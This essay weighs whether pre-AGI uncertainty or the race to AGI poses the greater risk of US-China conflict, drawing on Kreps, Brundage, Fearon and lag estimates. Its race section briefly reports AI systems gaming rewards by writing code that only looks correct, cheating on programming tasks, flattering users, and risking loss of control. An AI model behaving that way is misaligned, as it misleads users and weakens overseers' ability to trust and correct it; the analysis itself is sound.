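# Which threatens international security more: the uncertain period before AGI, or the race to reach it?

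## What is being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as part of a wider rivalry, and scholars of international relations have begun to ask how the attempt to build AGI affects the chances of war between them. One answer is that the danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI, when states may spend years expecting it without knowing how close anyone else is. Another is that it comes from the race to build AGI, because each side cuts corners for fear of coming second.

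Both answers appear in five papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume commissioned by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs, and RAND, an American research organization. The volume's preface compares the ambiguous period before AGI with the rapid, competitive race to reach it, which is closer to the papers' disagreement than the editors' framing of capability against ambiguity. In that framing, the greater risk comes either from the power of a mature AGI or from the unclear period while states are still developing it. Brundage does think that capable AI is dangerous, but he objects to the way companies and states compete for it.

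Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, worries more about the period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", than about the race to reach it. She argues that states tend to miscalculate when they cannot read one another's capabilities and intentions, and that the risk grows the longer this period lasts. She would therefore prefer AGI to come sooner, provided that the leading governments and companies can observe one another's progress.

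Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, thinks the problem is competition without common rules, because it rewards whoever skimps on safety and security. He grants that competition has many benefits, but thinks that if nothing changes, the result will probably be an international crisis or something worse. He proposes baseline safety standards, with ways to verify them and incentives to comply.

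The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, and Brundage spends much of his paper on verification. They differ mainly on speed.

### Definitions and dates

Some of the disagreement may be about timing. The editors did not ask for a common definition of AGI, of a race or of stability, and the papers do not share one. Karl Mueller of RAND, James Fearon of Stanford University and the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe wrote the other three papers. The five compare as follows.

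| Author | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across several cognitive domains | In 15 to 30 years, with AGI-like precursors possibly sooner |
| Brundage | Avoids leaning on the term; predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027, leaving robotics aside |
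| Mueller | AI that beats humans at a broad range of complex tasks and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s, then more than a few years to spread |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses humans at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |
| Fearon | Deliberately broad: anything from current models to superintelligence | No date; his argument does not depend on one |

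Counting from 2025, Kreps's window runs from 2040 to 2055. If Brundage is right about the date, little remains of the extended period that worries Kreps. But if Kreps is right, states face a generation of racing and uncertainty, which strengthens both arguments.

Definitions of AGI also differ. Mueller's requires a system to improve itself, whereas Brundage's forecast only requires computers to do computer work better and more cheaply than people. A system could meet Brundage's standard in 2027 without meeting Mueller's. Governments using different definitions might then disagree about whether the race was over.

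Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive field by the kind of margin the program AlphaGo has over the best human players in the board game Go. Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more a placeholder than a definition and prefers to ask what such a system could not do. For instance, it could not foresee which line of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

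An AGI race is a competition in which each state or company speeds up for fear that another will get there first. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But a race requires both sides to speed up, and Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to follow closely, let American firms do the pioneering, and then put the results to better use. In that case, the two countries would still be competing, but the United States would be doing most of the racing.

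As of October 2026, Brundage's deadline is less than fifteen months away, and Kreps's window does not open for another thirteen years. Henry and Shattuck (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, report that experts who met at Perry World House a year ago saw the United States ahead in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment, and China ahead in using AI across its economy and government. The experts also complained that the "AGI race" had no clear timeline, measure or idea of victory, and they generally thought strikes on data centers were unlikely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, however fast AGI arrives and whatever course it takes. They do not offer a plan to win the race or to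 slow it.

### Why states that would rather not fight sometimes do

Both arguments draw on ideas that political scientists developed long before the debate about AGI. One is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that the ships could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain.

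Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state can risk waiting to see what the other side does if it could survive being cheated, but not if its government believes that reaching AGI second means ruin.

He uses two games to show how states fail to cooperate, and they map fairly well onto the dispute between Kreps and Brundage. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters catch a stag, the outcome they all want most, if everyone stays at their post. A hunter who understands this and can control himself leaves to chase a rabbit only if he fears that someone else will, so better information about the others would help him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and in a single round defection is the only rational move, however well the players know each other. If the pursuit of AGI resembles a Stag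 Hunt, uncertainty is the problem to fix. If it resembles one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing more about the rival doesn't help, and somebody has to change the payoffs.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 100, that A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 60 to A (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to B (0.3 × 100 − 10), so both would be better off with any deal that gives A between 60 and 80. Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a deal.

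One is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chances of winning to 95 percent. A will refuse anything below 85, while B, which still puts A's chances at 70 percent, will concede at most 80. Announcing the weapon would not be enough to convince B, because A would have reason to claim one even if it had none. Fearon cites a historian's suggestion that deliberate Japanese secrecy may explain why many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

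The other cause is a commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit greater strength in the future. Suppose there are no secrets and the two sides are evenly matched today, but both know that A's chances of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. A can offer to keep splitting things evenly, but next year war will be worth 80 to A, so it will accept nothing less, and B can work that out now. Fighting today is worth 40 to B and waiting is worth at most 20, so B attacks even though it knows everything about A. Jervis had already noted that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a policy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the approach of superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

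B's attack is preventive because it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. Bombing data centers because their owner may have AGI in three years would be preventive, while hitting missiles that seem to be minutes from launch would be preemptive. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not. The "preemptive war" on Brundage's list of possible crises is preventive by these definitions.

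Strategic stability exists when no state sees an advantage in starting a war or striking first in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If two powers each keep some warheads on submarines that the other cannot find, neither gains by firing first. Fearon (2025) gives North Korea as the extreme case. It has a population 7 percent the size of that of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

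A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if an AI system allowed it to find and destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons in a single strike. Fearon thinks such a system is very unlikely. Mueller answers that deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a leader who wrongly expects such a system may attack anyway.

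### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The comparison is awkward because states race toward AGI during the period before it exists, so no stretch of time contains only the race.

The race and the uncertainty also make each other worse. A racing state has reasons to hide its progress, which leaves its rivals guessing, and a state that is guessing tends to assume the worst and speed up. Both authors concede this. Kreps lists arms racing among the results of ambiguity, and Brundage writes that intense competition could fuel worst-case assumptions about an adversary's progress. Counting crises that featured both dangers therefore wouldn't show which is the greater threat.

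The comparison also depends on what counts as a "risk". Kreps is mostly concerned with crises and wars that come out of miscalculation. Brundage lists preventive war and a "flash war" that automated systems escalate before humans can step in, but also catastrophic biological or cyber attacks carried out with AI's help and the loss of human control over an advanced system. If all of these count, the race looks worse, partly because Brundage lists more dangers. But the editors say "stability" in the volume generally refers to conflict between states, and counting only that would exclude a good part of his case by definition. It seems better to assess war, accident, misuse and loss of control separately. Fearon, for example, expects AGI to have little effect on the nuclear standoff between great powers but to help terrorists a good deal.

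The test needs two comparisons. The first is between two worlds in which states know equally little about one another's progress but race harder in one than in the other. If the harder race is clearly more dangerous, that supports Brundage, and Kreps cannot attribute the difference to uncertainty. The second is between two worlds in which states race equally hard but can see one another's progress in only one. If that world is clearly safer, that supports Kreps, and Brundage cannot attribute the difference to haste. The mixed cases are the informative ones. A fast race in which states can see one another's progress is roughly what Kreps recommends, and Brundage would still fear it. A slow and secretive approach to AGI should worry Kreps much more than Brundage.

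The commercial AI market is fairly close to a race in which rivals can see each other's progress. Vaynman and Volpe describe its advances as highly visible, and Brundage's evidence that companies already cut corners comes from this market. That evidence supports his argument about accidents, but it is weak evidence about war because Kreps's argument is about states with armies, not companies.

Uncertainty also has to be divided into two kinds before anyone can hold it fixed. The first concerns a rival's progress. A Chinese laboratory knows how far it has got, but Washington may not, and disclosure or inspection could narrow that gap. The second concerns AGI itself. Nobody, including the leading laboratory, knows how much work still separates that laboratory from AGI, or how much power AGI would give to whoever had it. Rivals who disclosed their progress to each other could therefore still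 be badly wrong about how much work remained. Kreps's "technological ambiguity" covers both kinds.

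## Why might uncertainty about a rival's progress be the greater danger?

Kreps does not number the steps of her argument, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI progress is hard to observe. Rivals can count missiles, but whatever makes one AI system better than another sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.
2. States that cannot see what a rival has, or cannot tell whether its purpose is attack or defense, assume the worst.
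3. States that assume the worst build up their own capabilities and start to fear that waiting will mean facing a stronger enemy. Striking early can then look rational, and even if nobody strikes, standoffs and crises become likely.
4. The danger therefore grows the longer the pre-AGI zone lasts.

The first premise is specific to AI. The second and third describe the security dilemma, which Kreps takes from Jervis, with the early Cold War as her main example. She adds that companies now do much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments. Chinese officials might mistake a product launch timed to please investors for a decision by the US government. Kreps thinks a company's misstep could set off an escalation that no government had chosen.

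The conclusion also depends on how risk builds up over time. If the chance of a war over AI were 2 percent in every year of the ambiguous period (an invented figure), the total chance would be about 26 percent over 15 years and 45 percent over 30, the two ends of Kreps's window for AGI. But the yearly chance may change. If governments pay little attention until AGI looks close, nearly all the danger falls in the last few years, and a long wait before then adds little. The wait might even reduce the danger if states used the time to learn how to interpret each other's actions.

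### The assumption of moderate transparency

Kreps assumes that key governments and rival companies can observe signs of capability such as benchmark scores, published evaluations, disclosures about models, the scale of training runs, and "compute footprints", meaning how much computing power a developer uses. This doesn't require anyone to publish a model or admit inspectors, and model architectures and training data can stay proprietary.

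Her argument starts from the difficulty of observing AI, yet it also assumes that states will have enough visibility to make a quick arrival at AGI safe. If outsiders can follow a rival's test scores and training runs, the first premise is only half true, and the period before AGI is less uncertain than she fears. If they cannot, the premise holds, but states would reach AGI without that visibility.

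Although the assumption may describe only the quick, fairly open approach that Kreps recommends, and not the slow, secretive one she fears, the two differ in both speed and openness, and openness seems to matter more. Kreps partly concedes this when she calls transparency a confounding factor.

She also recognizes a prisoner's dilemma that may keep states from being transparent, since a state that opens up while its rival keeps hiding may end up worse off. Democracies might publish test results to signal restraint or build alliances, she suggests, while China might calculate that secrecy gives it an edge in planning for crises or in deception. She answers that transparency can come in small, verifiable steps, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation.

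The volume's editors leave open whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely, but they think a good deal depends on it.

### How a belief could start a race

Jim Mitre, a RAND researcher and one of the volume's editors, agrees with Kreps. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that nations' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of the advantage of having it first, could become as critical as the technology itself. Mueller makes a similar point, that deterrence depends on what leaders believe.

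The most detailed account of how such a belief might work predates ChatGPT. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away, meaning close enough that a government could reach it within a few years by spending enough money.

Levin and Maas's answer depends on what they call the surface area of a problem, which is how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. A decade later, physicists had split the problem into pieces such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, and more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI the "runway", and a state's rush down it a sprint.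 They base their estimate of a sprint's size on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, each of which cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020.

While AGI is far off, a state gives up little by keeping an agreement, because breaking it would bring only modest gains, such as better tools for cyberattacks. But each government keeps reassessing whether any amount of money would let it sprint to AGI, and at some point it will decide that the answer is yes. It will then reason that its rival can sprint too. Levin and Maas expect it to start immediately, even if it is still unsure that the science is ready, and even if it never wanted AGI for aggressive purposes.

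Even a mistaken belief that AGI is near can lead a state to pursue it. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a program aimed at something like AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how ready the science was and that states may well repeat the mistake.

This supports Kreps only up to a point. The sprint starts from a belief about the state of the science, and a rival's disclosures might do little to correct that belief. Levin and Maas also describe the runway as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which better information does not solve. On their account, uncertainty helps determine when the race begins, but the danger after that comes from the race itself.

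They also suggested watching how laboratories and governments behave. If a laboratory suddenly attracts far more money, or a government turns nationalistic about AI research or puts opaque funding into private partnerships, outsiders should ask what it knows. In 2020 the signs were reassuring. No AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding, and no one credible was alleging a secret state project.

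The same test would give a positive result today. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts the AI capital spending of American technology firms at over $500 billion a year, about six times the budget of a sprint. Levin and Maas had assumed that the private sector could not afford even one sprint. But companies now spend this much to sell products, so spending is no longer good evidence of whether anyone believes AGI is within reach. A government that sprinted through private firms might be hard to detect.

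*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence on how officials might react. It reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players in an exercise risk nothing, so this is weak evidence of how far real leaders would go. It is better evidence that people facing the same scenario can disagree sharply because of what they believe about the technology.

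### What Washington and Beijing can see

Kreps's first premise is partly a question of fact, and another paper in the same volume assumes nearly the opposite. Vaynman and Volpe expect other companies and governments to see breakthroughs toward AGI fairly clearly, because private firms lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicize their achievements. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Vaynman and Volpe are mostly right about products, but that Kreps has a better case about everything else.

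Advanced AI needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can roughly estimate. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), puts the United States total at more than five million GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) dedicated to AI. Kreps lists tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use as ways to verify what a developer is doing, which seems at odds with her claim that AI lacks visible indicators. However, these methods can only show how much a country could train, not what it is training.

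Chinese models are easier to examine than Chinese plans. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so the US government can test their capabilities without spying. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because Z.ai has been publicly listed since January 2026, CAISI could also report its 2025 revenue ($105 million) and its market value, which rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion by mid-July.

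Beijing cannot download the best American models, because their developers keep the parameters private and sell access, but it may be able to learn about them through espionage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, advises treating China as a competent actor with advanced espionage. It doubts that American security will be good enough to stop China from following technical developments inside US projects. If that is right, Beijing may know more about American laboratories' work than the companies would like, while Washington has the Chinese models but little insight into the Chinese government.

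Several organizations have tried to measure how far China is behind. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a narrower gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only skills useful for cyberattack and defense. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek comes from a summary by the website Signal and Syntax. The estimates do not agree:

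| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on its index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI, via Signal and Syntax | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in several fields | About 8 months |
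| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall capabilities | Level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025 |
| The Cipher Brief | Chinese and American frontier models, no method given | 2 to 3 months |

The sources disagree partly because they test different things. AISI places two models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, while CAISI places DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broader set of tasks. Epoch's two figures also cover different groups, open-weight models and Chinese models, which only partly overlap.

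Converting scores into a lag in months is also difficult, because developers release models at intervals and progress comes in jumps. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 160 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 152 in September. Measuring from the January model puts the Chinese model eight months behind, which overstates the lag because the Chinese model scores higher. Measuring from the July model gives two months, which is too short because the Chinese model hasn't reached that score. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, draws a straight line between the two American scores. The line passes 152 in early February, which gives a lag of about seven months.

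The estimated lag for open-weight models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI reports a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on the index. It also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points equal about seven months.

Percentages make the gap look even smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the index's 2025 edition to show the gap falling from nine percent to two in thirteen months. But when two models both approach the top score on a test, the difference between their scores has to shrink, even if the lag in months does not. A model can therefore be at "near parity" with its rival on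 a test and still be seven months behind.

A short lag is also hard to interpret. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect GLM-5.2 of being an illegal "distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that it was trained on their outputs. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it were true, the lag would partly measure how fast a Chinese company can copy, and Washington could learn much less from it about whether China could take the lead.

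Even so, all the current estimates put China's best released models about two to eight months behind. The first premise therefore looks weak for released models, because governments know roughly who is ahead and by how much.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased models than about released ones. Brundage recalls that companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months before launching it. A developer that did so now could be ahead of what its released models show by as much as the estimated gap between the two countries.

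Advances in algorithms are also hard to see, and they make visible evidence, such as chip counts, less reliable. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, notes that new methods have cut the computing power needed to train and run models. A rival may therefore achieve a breakthrough with a number of chips that seemed too small a year earlier.

State programs may be the best hidden. Levin and Maas point out that a government could secretly support private companies and spread the computing across the country, rather than gather its scientists at a remote site as the Manhattan Project did. Vaynman and Volpe worry that states could use visible commercial work as cover for military work. Civilian and military AI look so alike that telling them apart would require access to code and internal systems, which few governments would grant to a rival.

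Secrecy also leaves states unsure of what their rivals know about them. The essay in AI Prospects cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. A government that believes its laboratories are secure may be wrong, and its rival may be reacting to work the government thinks is secret.

### What nobody can see

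Even complete openness would reveal only so much, because the leading developers have trouble measuring their own systems. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Pruet and colleagues add that newer models can reason for longer before they answer and, with enough computing power, solve problems they fail when they answer quickly. A test at one setting may therefore miss what the model can do at another.

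According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), officials and experts who met in the US Capitol in September 2025 thought that existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system could automate research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes, and they could not learn this from a high exam score. This weakens Kreps's argument, since published evaluations are the first of the signals she relies on. These evaluations seem to become less useful as models improve, which is when rivals would need them most.

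Forecasts do not resolve this uncertainty, because a government could find a respectable expert to support the view that AGI is less than a year away or that it is 25 years away. Brundage's date is the end of 2027, whereas *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median of 2050 among its experts, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Participants at the Capitol meeting noted that many experts now expect AGI sooner than they once did, but also that earlier forecasts had been unreliable.

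### Three kinds of uncertainty

Kreps also considers uncertainty about a rival's intentions, so there are three kinds of uncertainty: what a rival's AI can do, what the rival means to do with it, and what AGI would do for anyone who had it.

There is less uncertainty about a rival's capability than about other parts of its progress, at least for released models. Analysts' estimates of how far China lags differ by around half a year. Hidden models and programs widen the uncertainty, but a rival still needs chips and power, and it would have to keep a large project from leaking.

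Uncertainty about intentions is wider. Participants at the Capitol meeting thought that AGI played a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's thinking. China's "AI Plus" policy focuses on bringing AI into existing industries such as manufacturing and health care. But the Federation of American Scientists also reports signs of growing concern about advanced AI among China's policy elite, and stresses how little outsiders can see of its internal debates. American analysts are therefore unsure whether China is racing toward AGI at all. The uncertainty that Kreps says destabilizes great powers is mostly about how a rival interprets risk, how it responds to pressure and where it draws its red lines, none of which a benchmark score measures.

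The greatest uncertainty is about what AGI would do. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". OpenAI, which conducted the interviews, has an interest in governments taking its technology seriously, but reporting its interviewees' uncertainty does not obviously serve that interest.

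The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example about submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is planning twelve new missile submarines that should serve for decades, and better sensors might make them easy to find. Faster research might also help submarines hide as much as it helped others find them. A navy could not learn which effect would be larger by inspecting a Chinese data center, and even the engineers there would not know.

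How much the first uncertainty matters also depends on this third one. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that examine how rapid progress could turn a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. If that is right, a government has reason to panic over a six-month gap. The Cipher Brief argues instead that no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It adds that the US military can take more than a year to certify a model and its vendor. That is longer than any current estimate of the Chinese lag, so China could match the best American model before American forces were allowed to use it.

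This poses a difficulty for Kreps, because the transparency she assumes would mostly reduce uncertainty about capability, which is already the smallest of the three. It might help somewhat with intentions, since a government that lets others watch it also reveals something about its plans. It would do very little to reduce uncertainty about the effects of AGI, which no side understands. She could reply that shared ignorance is less dangerous than suspecting that the other side knows more. This seems plausible, but it is a narrower claim than the one she makes.

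### Can uncertainty restrain?

Kreps's second premise is that states assume the worst when they cannot see a rival's progress, but they may also assume that there is none. IAPS notes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the technology behind systems like ChatGPT, will lead to superintelligence. A leader who thinks AGI is hype has no reason to attack a data center to stop it.

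*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out what might lead a state to fight over AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes from it in *Import AI 430* (2025) that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a trap here for people who advise governments, since explaining to leaders what AI may soon do could make them more willing to fight over it. Levin and Maas considered a similar worry in 2020 but still thought it better to ask openly how close AGI was than to leave governments to guess in private.

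Leaders who do take AGI seriously may hesitate as well. Mueller observes that leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly when they go to war. Vaynman and Volpe think that a country with a temporary lead will be less tempted to overturn the international order because it will be unsure how big the lead is or how long it will last. The essay in AI Prospects makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that no state can be confident of winning an AI race because technical superiority often fails to bring victory and new weapons behave unpredictably in real wars. All states therefore have reason to prefer cooperation. The end of this uncertainty could be disastrous, because a state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

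These are good reasons to doubt that uncertainty leads straight to an attack, but weaker reasons to think that uncertainty is safe. A government unsure whether AGI is coming can wait to attack, but it can't as easily wait to build AGI, because building it insures the government against being wrong. Levin and Maas predict that governments will sprint for AGI while they still have doubts. So these reasons count less against the first half of Kreps's third premise, that uncertain states arm, than against the second half, that they strike.

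Restraint may also end abruptly if it depends on not believing in AGI. A government that has ignored AGI for years could change its mind after one impressive demonstration by a rival. It would then have little time, few people who understood the technology, and no habit of discussing it with its rival. Levin and Maas warned that states' early willingness to cooperate could give a false sense of security for a similar reason.

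The danger of sudden clarity is harder for Kreps to answer. She could say that steady disclosure would show a trailing state its position changing gradually, giving it time to adjust or negotiate, whereas under secrecy it could learn of the change all at once. But some states will learn from disclosure that they are losing, and a more accurate estimate of the leader's advantage does not ease the commitment problem.

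## Why might the race itself be the greater danger?

In his paper in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that racing is dangerous because AI is hard to make safe and secure, and being first brings benefits, so developers cut corners to gain an advantage. These shortcuts do more harm as governments adopt the technology for national security. Most of his argument would hold even if every developer could see what the others were doing, since a government that knew exactly how far behind it was could still have reason to hurry.

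Developers train a large neural network on more text than anyone could review, then give it increasingly hard problems and reward it for success, a method called reinforcement learning. Nobody can yet explain very well how the resulting systems work, and the rewards can reinforce the wrong behavior. If programmers approve code because it looks right, a system trained on their approval will learn to write code that looks right, even if it doesn't work. Brundage reports that current systems sometimes do this, and that they readily pander to their users' biases. In 2025, he thought the best argument that a system was safe was that it was too weak to do much damage, and he expected that argument to fail soon as systems improved.

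Even if a developer makes its own system safe, someone who cares less about safety can steal it. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

His evidence that companies already cut corners comes partly from their own safety policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do so. These clauses don't prove that any company has relaxed its safeguards, but they do show that the companies expect pressure to do so.

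He also looks at how long companies test a model before launch. In 2025 their published reports described outside testing that lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier a company might have held a model for many months. Brundage argues that improvements in testing can't fully explain the change, because companies would then have fixed more of the known faults before launch. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that it cheated on programming problems. These examples are suggestive, but he doesn't compare the rate of faults before and after testing got shorter, and more users would find more faults in any case.

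### What haste costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain more fully in *Against racing to AGI* why speed should make AI less safe. They say that an actor that puts speed first avoids any rule that might slow it down and tries to slow its competitors.

If racing doubles the pace of development, a model that would have led the field for a year leads it for six months. Safety researchers then have half as long to study it, and to use it in their research, before a more powerful one replaces it. The same happens at every later level of capability, so researchers will have done less safety work in total by the time AGI arrives. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety research.

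People who favor racing can reasonably reply that safety research needs advanced models. Researchers learn little about controlling a very capable system by studying a weak one, and a capable system might do some of the research itself. If so, slowing down would slow safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help. But much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and these tests do little good if the race keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. They also argue that better models won't prevent some of the dangers, such as the loser of an AGI race starting a war. Those dangers need political solutions, and legislation and negotiation take time.

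The argument for going slower depends mainly on what developers would do with the extra time. If they spent it on products, safety would improve less than the argument's supporters assume.

### Four kinds of crisis

The role of competition varies across the four crises Brundage lists: flash war, preemptive war, attacks by non-state actors and loss of control.

A flash war would resemble the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on two sides, or officers who rely too heavily on AI advice, would respond to each other faster than any leader could follow. Racing is the main cause of this danger, although the relevant race is to automate armed forces and doesn't require AGI. If one side's defenses react in seconds, the other side is at a disadvantage if it waits for a human decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an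 AI Race*, add that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Knowing how close a rival was to AGI wouldn't slow such an exchange, though it might help to know how the rival's automated weapons respond to a false alarm. Even then, Brundage warns that hotlines may be too slow to use once the shooting starts.

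Brundage calls it a preemptive war when a state attacks to stop a rival from acquiring an intolerable AI capability. Both racing and uncertainty would contribute to such a war. Speed is part of the danger, because he argues that the balance of power could change within weeks or months, whereas the nuclear powers of the Cold War had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction. Uncertainty also plays a part, because he expects the pressure to strike to become overwhelming "even with incomplete information". Better information might prevent a war that began with a false estimate of the rival's progress, but it would do less to stop a state that correctly saw itself falling behind.

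Terrorists need only a model good enough to help them design a pathogen or run a crippling cyberattack, not the best one. What Washington and Beijing know about each other has almost no effect on this risk. Racing adds to it somewhat, because a company in a hurry may release a model with weak safeguards or fail to protect it from theft. But the ability would also spread under slow progress, only later, so neither racing nor uncertainty seems to be the main cause.

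Kreps's and Brundage's concerns conflict over open-weight models. Kreps welcomes the US government's support for them because anyone can examine them, which makes a rival's progress easier to judge. Brundage worries about which models developers make freely available, because malicious users can download them too.

A company could lose control of its AI system even if it had no competitors. As Brundage puts it, it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want, and harder to ensure that they care. Racing leaves less time to solve this technical problem, and uncertainty about a rival matters mainly because it gives the developer a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower loss of control in which every system does what its owner intends. Companies and governments keep handing decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to those that do, and eventually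 people no longer control much. Competition drives this entire process, so this fifth case may fit Brundage's argument better than some of his own cases.

### How his forecasts have done

Brundage made several predictions for the end of 2025, and most of them set the date too early. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by then. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours. That is impressive, but it falls short of what he predicted.

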